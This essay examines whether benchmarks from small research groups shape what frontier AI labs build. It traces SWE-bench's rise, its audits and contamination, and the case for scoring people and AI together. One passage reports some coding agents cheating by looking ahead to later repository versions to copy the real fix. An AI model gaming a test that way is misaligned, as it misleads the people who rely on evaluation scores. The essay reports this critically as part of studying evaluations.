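# Can benchmarks from small research groups steer what frontier AI labs build?

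## What is a benchmark, and how does augmenting people differ from replacing them?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. Many of the best-known tests come from a university team, a nonprofit or a single researcher, with a tiny budget compared with those of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers think that if labs work towards the tests outsiders publish, outsiders might change what labs build by publishing different tests. Most of all, these researchers want labs to shift from building AI that works in people's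 place to building AI that makes people more capable.

### One task, taken apart

Suppose a team wants to know how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can keep a company's books. It writes 200 tasks. In one task, the input is a folder of 40 invoices, a bank statement for March, and an instruction to find which supplier a bakery paid twice and the amount. The permitted tools are a spreadsheet and a calculator, and the model has no internet access and a limit of 50 steps. The scoring rule is a short program that compares the model's reply with a reference answer, such as "Harlow Mills, £412", and gives one point for a match and zero otherwise. A model that gets 124 of the 200 tasks right scores 62 percent. The team reports that score, and most readers never check how it was produced.

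*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that a research community takes to represent some task or ability. Representation is the weak point, because whether 200 puzzles about invoices can fairly stand in for bookkeeping is a matter of judgement. The score also depends on the set-up. With a better spreadsheet tool, or 100 steps instead of 50, the same model might reach 70 percent. The model also works alone, so it cannot ask the bakery's bookkeeper whether the second payment was a deposit, and it would get no credit for asking.

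A benchmark becomes saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates models. If three models get 193, 194 and 195 of 200 tasks right, and a fresh draw of similar tasks would shift each score by two or three, their ranking is mostly luck. If four of the reference answers are wrong, a model that solved every task correctly would score only 196, so the scores also have almost no room to rise.

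Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. If the team posts its invoices and the answers online and a lab's web crawler collects the page, the lab's next model may reply "Harlow Mills, £412" without opening an invoice. Its score would then rise without any improvement in its bookkeeping. The team can check for this by changing the names and amounts and running the test again.

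University groups produce many of these tests, including SWE-bench, a test of software repair that began at Princeton. Several nonprofits also specialise in them. ARC Prize runs puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for machines, Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Companies that sell data to the labs make benchmarks too. Scale AI, for example, built the academic test Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The labs also write their own. OpenAI's GDPval compares models' work with that of human professionals, and the newsletter Every (2026) put frontier models at about 85 percent on it in May.

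A benchmark from a small organization can lead a lab to spend heavily. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC Prize's puzzles. Spending that much shows that a lab wanted the score, but not that it built a different model because of the benchmark.

### One model, two uses

Automation means using AI to do a task in a person's place. Augmentation means using AI to increase what a person can do while that person still does or decides part of the work. The same model can be used for both.

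In the bakery example, the owner could send the whole folder to the model at the end of each month. The model finds the double payment, writes to Harlow Mills for a refund and closes the accounts, and the owner lets the bookkeeper go. Alternatively, the bookkeeper could stay and have the model flag every odd payment, with its reasons and the invoice behind each one. She sees that one "duplicate" is a deposit she agreed by phone, follows up on the others, and uses the hours saved to check three years of old accounts she never had time for. The model is the same in both cases, but the bookkeeper needs things from it that the owner does not, such as reasons she can verify and a fair indication of how sure it is. The scoring program above gives no credit for either.

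The same use of a model can count as both augmenting and replacing people. Even in the second story, the model has automated the comparison of invoices with the bank statement, so the label depends on whether one looks at that task or at the bookkeeper's whole job. The label can also change over time, if the owner notices that the bookkeeper now needs only two days a week.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) places the distinction between augmenting and replacing people on a five-level scale of human involvement. At H1 the AI handles a task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input. At H3 the person and the AI are equal partners who do better together than either would alone. At H4 the AI cannot succeed without human input, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. H1 and H2 favour automation, while H3 to H5 favour augmentation.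 Shao and colleagues add that a higher level is not inherently better, since different tasks suit different levels.

### The Turing trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell its answers from a human's. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks this aim has guided thousands of researchers and entrepreneurs ever since. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that it leads to bad outcomes, basing his case on bargaining power.

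A machine that lets people do what they could not do before is a complement to their labour. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, and still needs the worker. A machine that copies what workers already do is a substitute, which lowers the value of their labour and sends more of the gains to the machine's owner. Brynjolfsson grants that both kinds raise productivity, and that a fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely. But people no longer needed for production would depend on those who control the technology, and would have no labour to withhold if decisions went against them. Nobody else can own what the bookkeeper knows about her suppliers while it is only in her head, but a company can own it once it is in software. The trap Brynjolfsson describes is that political power tends to follow economic power as it concentrates,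 and people without either have no way to improve their position.

Brynjolfsson also gives reasons why societies would favour machines that replace people. Researchers find existing human skills convenient to copy because people have already shown that the tasks are possible. Managers can use a machine for one task and measure the saving without redesigning the business. US tax law also favours capital over labour, with top federal rates in 2021 of 37 percent on income from labour and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. He thinks replacing people is also poor economics. If an inventor had automated all the work of ancient Greece, he argues, the Greeks would have had abundant leisure and clay pots but nothing like modern living standards or health, because most of the value economies have created since then came from new goods and services. As a first step, he wants to replace the Turing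 test with "practical benchmarks that steer progress" towards systems that exceed anything people could do alone.

Some of the early labour-market evidence fits his account. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) use records from ADP, a payroll company, to track employment since the release of ChatGPT. Their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports a 19 percent employment gap for young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. The declines are concentrated where employers use AI to automate work rather than to complement workers. The three economists call their findings descriptive indicators, not causal estimates, and they see no widespread displacement so far. The findings do not show whether benchmarks played any part in the declines.

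Three other economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), make the most direct objection in *The Turing Transformation*, arguing that the engineer's aim doesn't determine who gains. A tool that copies a skill hurts the people who sell that skill and helps everybody who lacked it. Most London taxi drivers studied for three to four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps copied that skill and taxi drivers' wages fell, but people who could drive and not navigate could now enter the trade. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018; Agrawal and colleagues say more than ten times as many people drive for Uber alone. Computers and the internet gave people abilities they had never had, which is augmentation by most definitions, but they also raised the pay of the well educated and shrank the middle of the labour market.

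They use a model to show when automation helps. A job has two tasks, and output is the smaller of the two results, Y = min(y₁, y₂), so neither task is useful without the other. Only experts do task 1 well, but anyone can do task 2. Every worker has two hours and could earn w an hour elsewhere. An expert who does both tasks produces 1 unit of output. If an AI takes over task 1 at a cost of c per unit, splitting the job wastes a share β of the output. Each worker, expert or not, can then spend both hours on task 2, for a net output of 2(1 − β)(1 − c).

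With w = 0.3, β = 0.4 and c = 0.3, values chosen here for illustration, that comes to 0.84. Non-experts, who earned 0.6 elsewhere, can now earn up to 0.84 if firms compete for them. Experts, who could bargain for as much as 1, fall to the same level. For one expert and two non-experts, total pay rises from at most 2.2 to 2.52, and inequality shrinks. If everyone is an expert, pay only falls, and the model reproduces Brynjolfsson's trap.

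This is a good objection to the idea that automation as such hurts workers, but a weaker one to the fear about power. The non-experts gain because, in the model, only people do task 2. An AI that did both tasks would leave neither group with any work to sell. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains for themselves.

Workers want a good deal of automation. In early 2025, Shao and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. For 46.1 percent of the tasks, the average answer favoured letting an AI do the whole task, even after the survey had prompted workers to think about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. The most common reason, given in 69 percent of the favourable responses, was to free time for more valuable work. Yet in 45.2 percent of the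 occupations, the level workers most often wanted was equal partnership (H3). These results are compatible because people would like to hand over the tedious tasks within a job they keep. Doing so automates the task but augments the worker, so a measure that penalised every automated step would misrepresent what workers want.

### The claim about benchmarks

Brynjolfsson proposed an idea in one sentence in 2022 that has since become a programme. Its proponents claim that benchmarks which score AI alone draw development towards replacing people, and that scoring people together with AI would draw it towards augmenting them. They make this case in two position papers at a leading machine-learning conference, which present arguments for a course of action and not experimental results. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for centaur evaluations,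 in which a person and an AI solve a task together and receive a joint score. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, use the term "Replacement Paradigm" for the current convention, under which researchers consider a problem solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline.

The reasoning is that developers improve what they measure. Kulveit and colleagues list abilities that solo tests mostly neglect, such as asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or adapting to what a partner already knows. They also cite earlier work by Bansal and others, in which making an AI more accurate on its own could leave the human-AI team worse off, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. In the bookkeeping test, a model that replied "possibly Harlow Mills, but ask whether the second payment was a deposit" would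 score zero, even though the bookkeeper would want that reply. Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests as an inexpensive first screen, before trials with simulated partners and then with real ones.

The claim requires both that benchmarks influence what labs build and that a lab pursuing a higher team score ends up with a better helper rather than a more independent machine. The position papers assert more about the first condition than they show, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that economic models of innovation rarely cover how leaderboards and benchmark design direct research. On the second, there is at least one sign that team scores and solo scores reward different things. *CentaurBench* (2026) tests models both on doing a task themselves and on advising a weaker AI model that stands in for the worker, and the two rankings were only modestly correlated.

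A figure in Kulveit and colleagues' own paper is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim that benchmarks push AI towards replacing people. Anthropic automatically classifies how people use its Claude models, and in its latest count 52 percent of tasks were augmentation, up from 47 percent in 2025. The classification is Anthropic's own and covers only its users. Still, the share rose while, by Kulveit and colleagues' account, nearly every prominent benchmark scored AI alone, so any push those benchmarks give towards replacement has not determined how people use the models.

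## How did SWE-bench become a target for frontier labs?

Seven researchers, six of them at Princeton University, published the software-repair test SWE-bench in October 2023, when the best model solved less than 2% of its tasks. By early 2025, OpenAI had paid software developers to clean up the tasks, and Anthropic had published a post devoted to its model's score. SWE-bench had become an optimisation target, a score that AI developers try to raise, though the score never depended on how well an AI worked with a person.

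### From a bug report to a score

GitHub is a website where developers keep their projects' code in repositories. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an "issue" describing it. Somebody then changes the code and submits the change as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. A careful contributor also adds tests, short programs that run the code and check the result.

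Jimenez, Yang and colleagues turned these records into tasks in *SWE-bench* (2023). They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed software that would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

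OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to the issue, Django's login function should not query the database when there is no username. The model receives that text and all of Django's code as it stood before the fix, but not the developers' fix or the tests used for scoring. It has to write a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The developers' fix was two lines long and made the function stop if the username or password was missing. A scoring program applies the model's patch and runs the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, to check whether the fault is gone. It also runs tests that passed both before and after, to check whether the patch has broken something else. The model gets the point only if all the tests pass.

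Most fixes are longer than that, but still short compared with the code around them. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the developers' fix changes 33 lines in a repository of 438,000 lines of code and about 3,000 files, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right lines.

In the first SWE-bench trials, models could not search the code themselves. A keyword search picked out files, and the model had to write its patch from them in one attempt. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved the most tasks, 1.96 percent. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the real fix had changed, it solved 4.8 percent. In one search setting, the keyword search found none of the right files for almost half the tasks. Part of the low score therefore came from the set-up, and anyone who gave a model a better way to explore the code could expect to beat it.

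The recipe was also cheap. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), John Yang, who led the work with Carlos Jimenez, recalls that they sketched the idea on a whiteboard in one day in June 2023. OpenAI had employed people to write the tests for HumanEval, an earlier coding benchmark. "We didn't have that kind of money," Yang says, so they looked for tests that developers had already written. They spent the next three or four months making the results reproducible. The recipe also works for other repositories, and the team released 19,000 more pairs of issues and fixes as training material.

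### A slow start and then a race

Few people used SWE-bench in the first months after its release. Yang told the podcast Latent Space, in *[State of Code Evals] After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks* (2025), that "people didn't really touch it too much". Ofir Press, another of the creators, says in Forward Future's *Revolutionizing Programming with SWE-bench and SWE-agent* that people were afraid to attempt the tasks because they looked so hard. Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that are more self-contained, because they thought the full test might intimidate people who were building early systems.

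Yang says that interest in SWE-bench took off, and an arms race began, when the start-up Cognition launched Devin in March 2024. Devin is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. Yang played no part in the work, but Cognition had emailed him about two weeks before the launch to say it had a good score on his benchmark.

Forward Future instead credits the renewed interest to SWE-agent, an agent the Princeton team built. It let a model scroll through a file 100 lines at a time and used a checking program called a linter to catch careless edits such as duplicated lines. The team had hoped it would score 6 percent on SWE-bench, and it scored 13. Yang's account seems more credible because he helped build SWE-agent and had reason to credit it, yet did not, though he was recalling events from more than a year and a half earlier. Either way, the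 first big gains came from a start-up and a university, not a frontier lab.

The gains also came more from better software around the models than from better models. This software, called a scaffold, controls which files the model sees, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of the Lite tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3 percent with a later one. A group that couldn't afford to train a model could therefore still top the leaderboard, and Yang says the team eventually accepted more than 300 entries. To climb the leaderboard, entrants had to build an agent that worked alone.

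Some observers expected this. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, praised SWE-bench in May 2024 because models did so badly on it. He compared such a benchmark to a failing software test, which engineers use to decide what to work on next (Konwinski, 2024, *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*). At the time, the leading entry scored 12.5 percent and the runner-up 3.8 percent. By 5 August, the best agents had reached 20 percent on the full set and 43 percent on SWE-bench Lite.

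### OpenAI's 500 tasks

OpenAI took up SWE-bench partly for safety reasons. In its Preparedness Framework, a system for tracking dangerous capabilities, the company treated unaided software engineering as a key part of the "Medium" level of risk from autonomous models. A benchmark with impossible tasks would make a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it was.

OpenAI found quite a few tasks like that. In one, a user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, had reported that the software ignored one of its settings. To pass, a patch had to issue a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen while discussing their fix. The report did not mention a warning, and the model could not read the discussion.

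OpenAI worked with 93 experienced Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. They flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks because the description was too vague, and 61.1 percent because the tests might fail a correct solution. Some tasks had both faults, and OpenAI dropped 68.3 percent in all. It selected 500 of the remaining tasks and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which Jimenez and Yang also worked on.

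GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent on Verified and 16 percent on the original, using the best scaffold for each set. Verified contains a larger share of quick fixes, and the reviewers thought only 45 of its 500 tasks would take an engineer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the original had understated the models' abilities.

The screening took about 5,000 expert reviews, far more than the original team, which had chosen its tests because they were free, could have afforded. It also put a frontier lab's name on the result. OpenAI says Verified became a standard metric in the release announcements of frontier models. SWE-bench's list of coverage, *Press*, includes a January 2025 post by Anthropic called "Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Labs were therefore promoting new models with the same score that OpenAI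 used as a danger signal in its safety framework.

In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI who helped create Verified, gives two reasons why the benchmark caught on. First, once the tests run on a computer, checking a solution is almost trivial, so anyone can score a model quickly, without human judges, and compare the result across the industry. Second, the timing was right. She says benchmarks catch on when models score perhaps 20 percent or less, because developers then have some initial success to improve on. Her colleague Olivia Watkins calls Verified one of the "North Star" benchmarks the field used to measure progress in coding.

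This is good evidence that developers worked towards the score, since it comes from people inside a lab that did so. It is weaker evidence about what the score changed, because Glaese and Watkins talk about the field in general and neither names a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without SWE-bench.

Small score differences in the launch tables meant less than they appeared to. According to Epoch AI, the scaffold affects the result as much as the model does. Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the others have technical faults, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, while Anthropic's more recent releases use all 500. By early 2026, the host of Latent Space was joking that the labs must have a group chat where they took turns raising the record by 0.1 points.

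### Two audits

The best score on Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026, a slower pace than in the previous two years. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks (27.6 percent of the set) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow because they required details that the issue didn't specify. To pass one task from Pylint, a code-checking tool, a patch had to create a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too broad and checked for things nobody had requested. The original pull request for one such task had fixed three separate issues, but the model received the text of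 only one. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

These percentages apply only to the tasks that o3 kept failing, and amount to about 82 faulty tasks out of the full set of 500. A model that solved every other task and none of those would score 83.6 percent, which left the leading models less than three points to gain legitimately.

Some models were also passing tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score on the full set. In one of them, again from Django, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, which could have come only from its training data.

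OpenAI then tested its own and other companies' models for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get a second model to reproduce what it had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line login fix from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from inside another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the problem and the solution from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI reports examples but no rate, so it is unknown how much memorization raised each model's score. The contamination arose because the tasks came from public repositories, which labs use as training data.

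Agents could cheat more crudely by looking ahead to later versions of a repository, where they could find the real fix. Yang says that researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research group, noticed some agents doing this. The Princeton team also began requiring entrants to submit a full record of each agent's steps, so that other people could check for such cheating.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified, and it urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test that Scale AI had built on the same principle, with longer tasks in several programming languages. Scale AI had used the SWE-bench name without involving the Princeton team. Yang told Latent Space that he would have enjoyed being part of it but did not mind. Latent Space noted that OpenAI's models trailed on Pro, so the recommendation was not obviously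 self-serving.

Pro lost its usefulness much faster than Verified had. The pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI ran another audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final call, judged 200 of them to be broken. Software engineers, five to a task, reviewed them separately and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken, and it withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

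If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn a model only 70 percent. At least ten points of the top score must therefore have come from broken tasks. Some of that may be harmless, because OpenAI found that some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes through. A model can also guess what an overly strict test requires. Points earned in either way are weak evidence that the software now works.

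OpenAI traces these faults to how SWE-bench was built. Issues and pull requests are part of a conversation, often a long one, in which people work out a solution together. The tests in a pull request check the solution those people settled on and were never meant to judge anyone else's. SWE-bench kept the opening message and the final tests but dropped the discussion in between. Human contributors routinely deal with vague issues by asking questions, but a model that cannot ask is left with a defective task, so OpenAI was right to remove such tasks from a test of solo work. However, this also removed many of the cases in which a good question would have mattered most.

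### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

In March 2026 METR reported a study in which four active maintainers, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches by AI models as if they were ordinary pull requests. The patches covered 95 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers knew that each patch had passed the automatic tests, but not whether a person or a model had written it.

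Maintainers disagree with one another, and they may reject a fix today that was merged in the past. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which had been merged. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of them, and METR scored the models relative to that rate. A model whose patches would be merged for 34 percent of the tasks thus gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The models' average score fell by 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem. The maintainers' scores also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR considers that result shaky, and it largely disappears if one counts only models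 that were the best at the time.

METR's study is evidence against reading a score of 60 percent as "solves 60 percent of real issues", but METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The reviewers also lacked some of the automatic checks they normally rely on, and newer models might do better.

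One of METR's findings seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. In a side check, the maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would have accepted. OpenAI had found faulty tests in more than half of the tasks it examined. But OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be more common, and METR's sample was small. The tests could well be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, and the two errors need not cancel out.

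Maintainers also consider code quality, but they still judge only the finished patch. Suppose two agents submit the same two-line fix to Django's login function. One first asks whether a missing password should count as well, then explains the fault so clearly that the developer spots a similar one elsewhere. The other says nothing. Both get one point on SWE-bench, because the score doesn't include the question, the explanation or what the developer learned. METR's maintainers would have had no reason to prefer either agent. SWE-bench also can't measure how well an AI reviews a person's patch, because a model can only submit a patch of its own.

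Yang now makes much the same complaint about his own field. In the position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers are fixated on having agents complete tasks autonomously and treat a benchmark's difficulty as a proxy for its practical value. They describe a "clarification spiral", in which an agent starts work without checking what the user has left unsaid, the user rejects the result and explains further, and the agent misunderstands something else. A pass-or-fail score records only whether the agent succeeded. They want researchers to measure how well an agent understands what the user meant, how easily the user can redirect it midway, how easily the user can tell whether its work is right, and how well it adapts to the user over time.

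Wang and colleagues have some evidence that this is a practical problem. On Verified, agents' patches are consistently longer than the developers' fixes, even where success rates are high, so people have more code to read. They also cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84 percent of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half did not trust the output. They offer their larger claim, that the next big gains will come from how agents work with people, as a hypothesis.

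People at OpenAI have noticed the gap too. Glaese says developers care whether code is clean, easy to maintain and written the way their team likes to solve problems, and that these are harder to measure. Watkins would like to see figures on how much AI is replacing people in real work and how much it is augmenting them.

### What the creators wanted

Jimenez and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they wanted harder benchmarks to help shape how language models develop, and they described progress on SWE-bench as a step towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". Press has been the most explicit about this aim. PyTorch's announcement of his 2025 talk, *Towards Autonomous Language Model Systems*, says that "academics on tight budgets can have a substantial impact in steering the research community" towards autonomous systems. It cites more than two million downloads of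 SWE-bench and the use of the team's work by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Wide use does not prove that the labs changed course, but scores and products have moved towards autonomy, as the benchmark's makers intended.

Kilian Lieret, who worked on SWE-agent, told Forward Future that tools like it would make programmers much more productive in the short term. In the same interview, Press guessed that in ten to fifteen years there might be no need for traditional programmers, with people left to specify what they want and check the result.

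Yang's views have changed the most. He told Snorkel AI that he began his doctorate at Stanford "more autonomy-driven", and that two years there had convinced him that collaboration between people and AI matters. His newer benchmarks nonetheless score models on their own. In CodeClash, models write programs that compete against each other. In ProgramBench, they rebuild 200 existing programs from scratch, and every frontier model scored zero when the benchmark came out in 2026. Snorkel AI (2026), with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, released Senior SWE-Bench, which brings back some of the vagueness that OpenAI had filtered out. It gives agents long tasks with realistically incomplete instructions, and the best models fail more than three-quarters of them. It still assesses the agent and not a person working with it.

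Quick back-and-forth between users and coding agents is hard to benchmark, partly for practical reasons. The host of Latent Space suggested to Yang that users want this kind of exchange, but that it is "terrible for a benchmark author". Yang largely agreed. He said he was jealous of the records that Cognition and Cursor, a maker of coding tools, have of how people work with their agents. He thinks a university group would have to build a product that people use all the time, or simulate the users, to get similar data.

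## How does a published score change what a lab builds?

A benchmark can change what a lab builds by giving it a reason to improve something or by making the improvement easier. SWE-bench did both. It gave developers a score to compete on, and its method of turning old pull requests into tasks later gave them practice material for their models. A measure of how well an AI helps a person could also give labs a reason to improve, but it is much harder to turn into practice material.

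### How a lab responds to a score

A school that pays teachers by test results gets more test practice and less teaching of whatever the test leaves out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled such problems mathematically in 1991. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies their model to AI, with the benchmark designer as the employer and the lab as the worker. Andreas Haupt also co-wrote the position paper that called for centaur evaluations.

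The designer first announces how much each test item counts. The lab then decides how much effort to put into several activities. It can do more pretraining, which teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text. It can fine-tune the model on worked examples. Or it can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The efforts form a list, a, with one number per activity, and the results form a list, y, with one number per test item:

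y = Aa + ε

A is a table with a row for each item and a column for each activity. Each entry is the number of points one more unit of that activity adds to that item. The last term, ε, is luck, which averages zero. Two training runs with the same budget can turn out differently, and so can two runs of the same test. Another table, Σ, gives the variance of the luck on each item and how much the luck on different items moves together.

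Effort costs ½aᵀCa, where C is a table of how expensive the activities are. (The raised T turns a list or table on its side so that the multiplication works.) With a single activity the cost is ½Ca², so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The designer multiplies each result in the list y by its weight in the list v and adds up the products to get the published score, vᵀy. Most benchmarks give every item the same weight.

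Haupt and colleagues assume that the lab wants a high score but dislikes cost and risk. If r is the strength of its dislike of risk, the lab chooses a to make this as large as possible:

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The terms are the expected score, the cost of effort, and a penalty for how unpredictable the score is. The lab keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when Aᵀv = Ca. Solving for a gives the lab's best effort:

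a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv

Aᵀv is how much one more unit of each activity raises the score, and C⁻¹ scales this down for expensive activities. The lab puts no effort into a zero-weight item for its own sake, so that item improves only if work on another item happens to help it.

With this effort, the expected results are Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. Haupt and colleagues call M the improvability of the items. An item is highly improvable if activities that take little effort raise its expected result a lot.

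The designer's problem is to find the weights that do the most good. A list w gives the value to society of one more point on each item. It might seem natural to use w as the weights, but that ignores luck. The net benefit of the weights v is

W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

This is the value of the improvements, minus the lab's costs and the risk it bears. (The middle term is just ½aᵀCa with the lab's best effort filled in.) At the highest point of W, a small change in v makes no difference, so Mw − Mv − rΣv = 0. Moving the terms in v to one side gives (M + rΣ)v = Mw, and the best weights are

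v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

For a single item with value w, improvability x and noise variance s, the formula for the weight becomes v* = xw/(x + rs). Without noise, the weight equals the item's value. Noise lowers the weight, most of all for items that are hard to improve.

### A precise item and a valuable one

Suppose a benchmark has two items. The autonomy item tests whether a model can repair software alone, and the augmentation item tests how much better a bookkeeper does with the model's help. The numbers here are illustrative. Let r = 1, and let M be the identity matrix, so each item has its own activity and both items respond equally well to effort. The autonomy item has value 1 and noise 0.1. The augmentation item has value 2, but its noise is also 2 because people vary so much.

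The best weights are 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91 for autonomy and 2/(1 + 2) = 0.67 for augmentation. Augmentation gets the smaller weight even though it is worth twice as much to society. Because M is the identity, the weights also equal the expected improvements, so the lab improves autonomy more than augmentation.

If the designer cuts the noise on the augmentation item to 0.5, that item's best weight rises to 2/1.5 = 1.33, which is higher than the other item's. Quadrupling the number of participants would achieve this if all the noise came from differences between people. It would not reduce noise from training, since a lab can still have an unlucky training run however many bookkeepers take the test.

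The net benefit, W, is 0.45 for a benchmark with only the autonomy item. Adding the noisy augmentation item raises it to 1.12, and cutting that item's noise to 0.5 raises it to 1.79. In this example, even a very noisy measure of helpfulness is worth including, and making it more precise adds as much benefit as including it did. If augmentation were also half as improvable, its best weight at the original noise would fall to 0.4 and the expected improvement to 0.2.

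The formula for the lab's effort contains neither r nor Σ, so once the weights are fixed, a lab in this model works just as hard on a noisy item as on a precise one. Noise matters because the designer treats the lab's risk as a loss, or equivalently because the lab would want a higher expected return before accepting that risk. An employer can offer that return in wages, but a university team has nothing to offer, and a lab that dislikes a noisy test can leave it out of its launch announcement. Haupt and colleagues leave to future work which benchmarks labs choose to enter and which scores they disclose, though for a small group those choices may matter more than the exact weights.

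The basic model also gives the designer too much power because doubling every weight doubles the lab's effort. A university team could not double OpenAI's effort by doubling the points on its test. In a more realistic extension, two labs compete, and the one with the higher score wins a bigger prize, such as attention, customers and later contracts. The gap between the two prizes then sets the strength of the incentive, and the designer controls only the items' relative weights.

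The formula for the best weights has the same form in this extension, but the number that replaces r can be negative, in which case noisy items should get extra weight. This happens when the prize is so large that both labs overspend on a race that only one can win. A noisier score makes extra effort less rewarding, so the labs spend less. I would not publish noisy benchmarks on this basis, because the extension assumes that the two labs are identical and it therefore doesn't matter which one wins. In real life, a noisy score can send customers to the worse AI model.

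### An audit of existing test questions

Haupt and colleagues also examined what current test questions reward. They used OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU (academic and professional subjects), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues), PIQA (physical common sense) and several sets of maths problems. For each question, they separately estimated how much workers value what it tests, how easily a lab could improve on it, and how noisy it is. They did not calculate a final set of best weights.

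To estimate value, Haupt and colleagues reused a survey in which Shao and others asked 1,500 workers about tasks from their own jobs. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI to automate each task and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. Haupt and colleagues grouped the tasks into 24 broad work activities, such as scheduling work or interpreting information for others. For each activity, they calculated the share of tasks that workers strongly wanted automated and the share in which workers strongly wanted to keep human involvement. They treated the wish for human involvement as a wish for augmentation.

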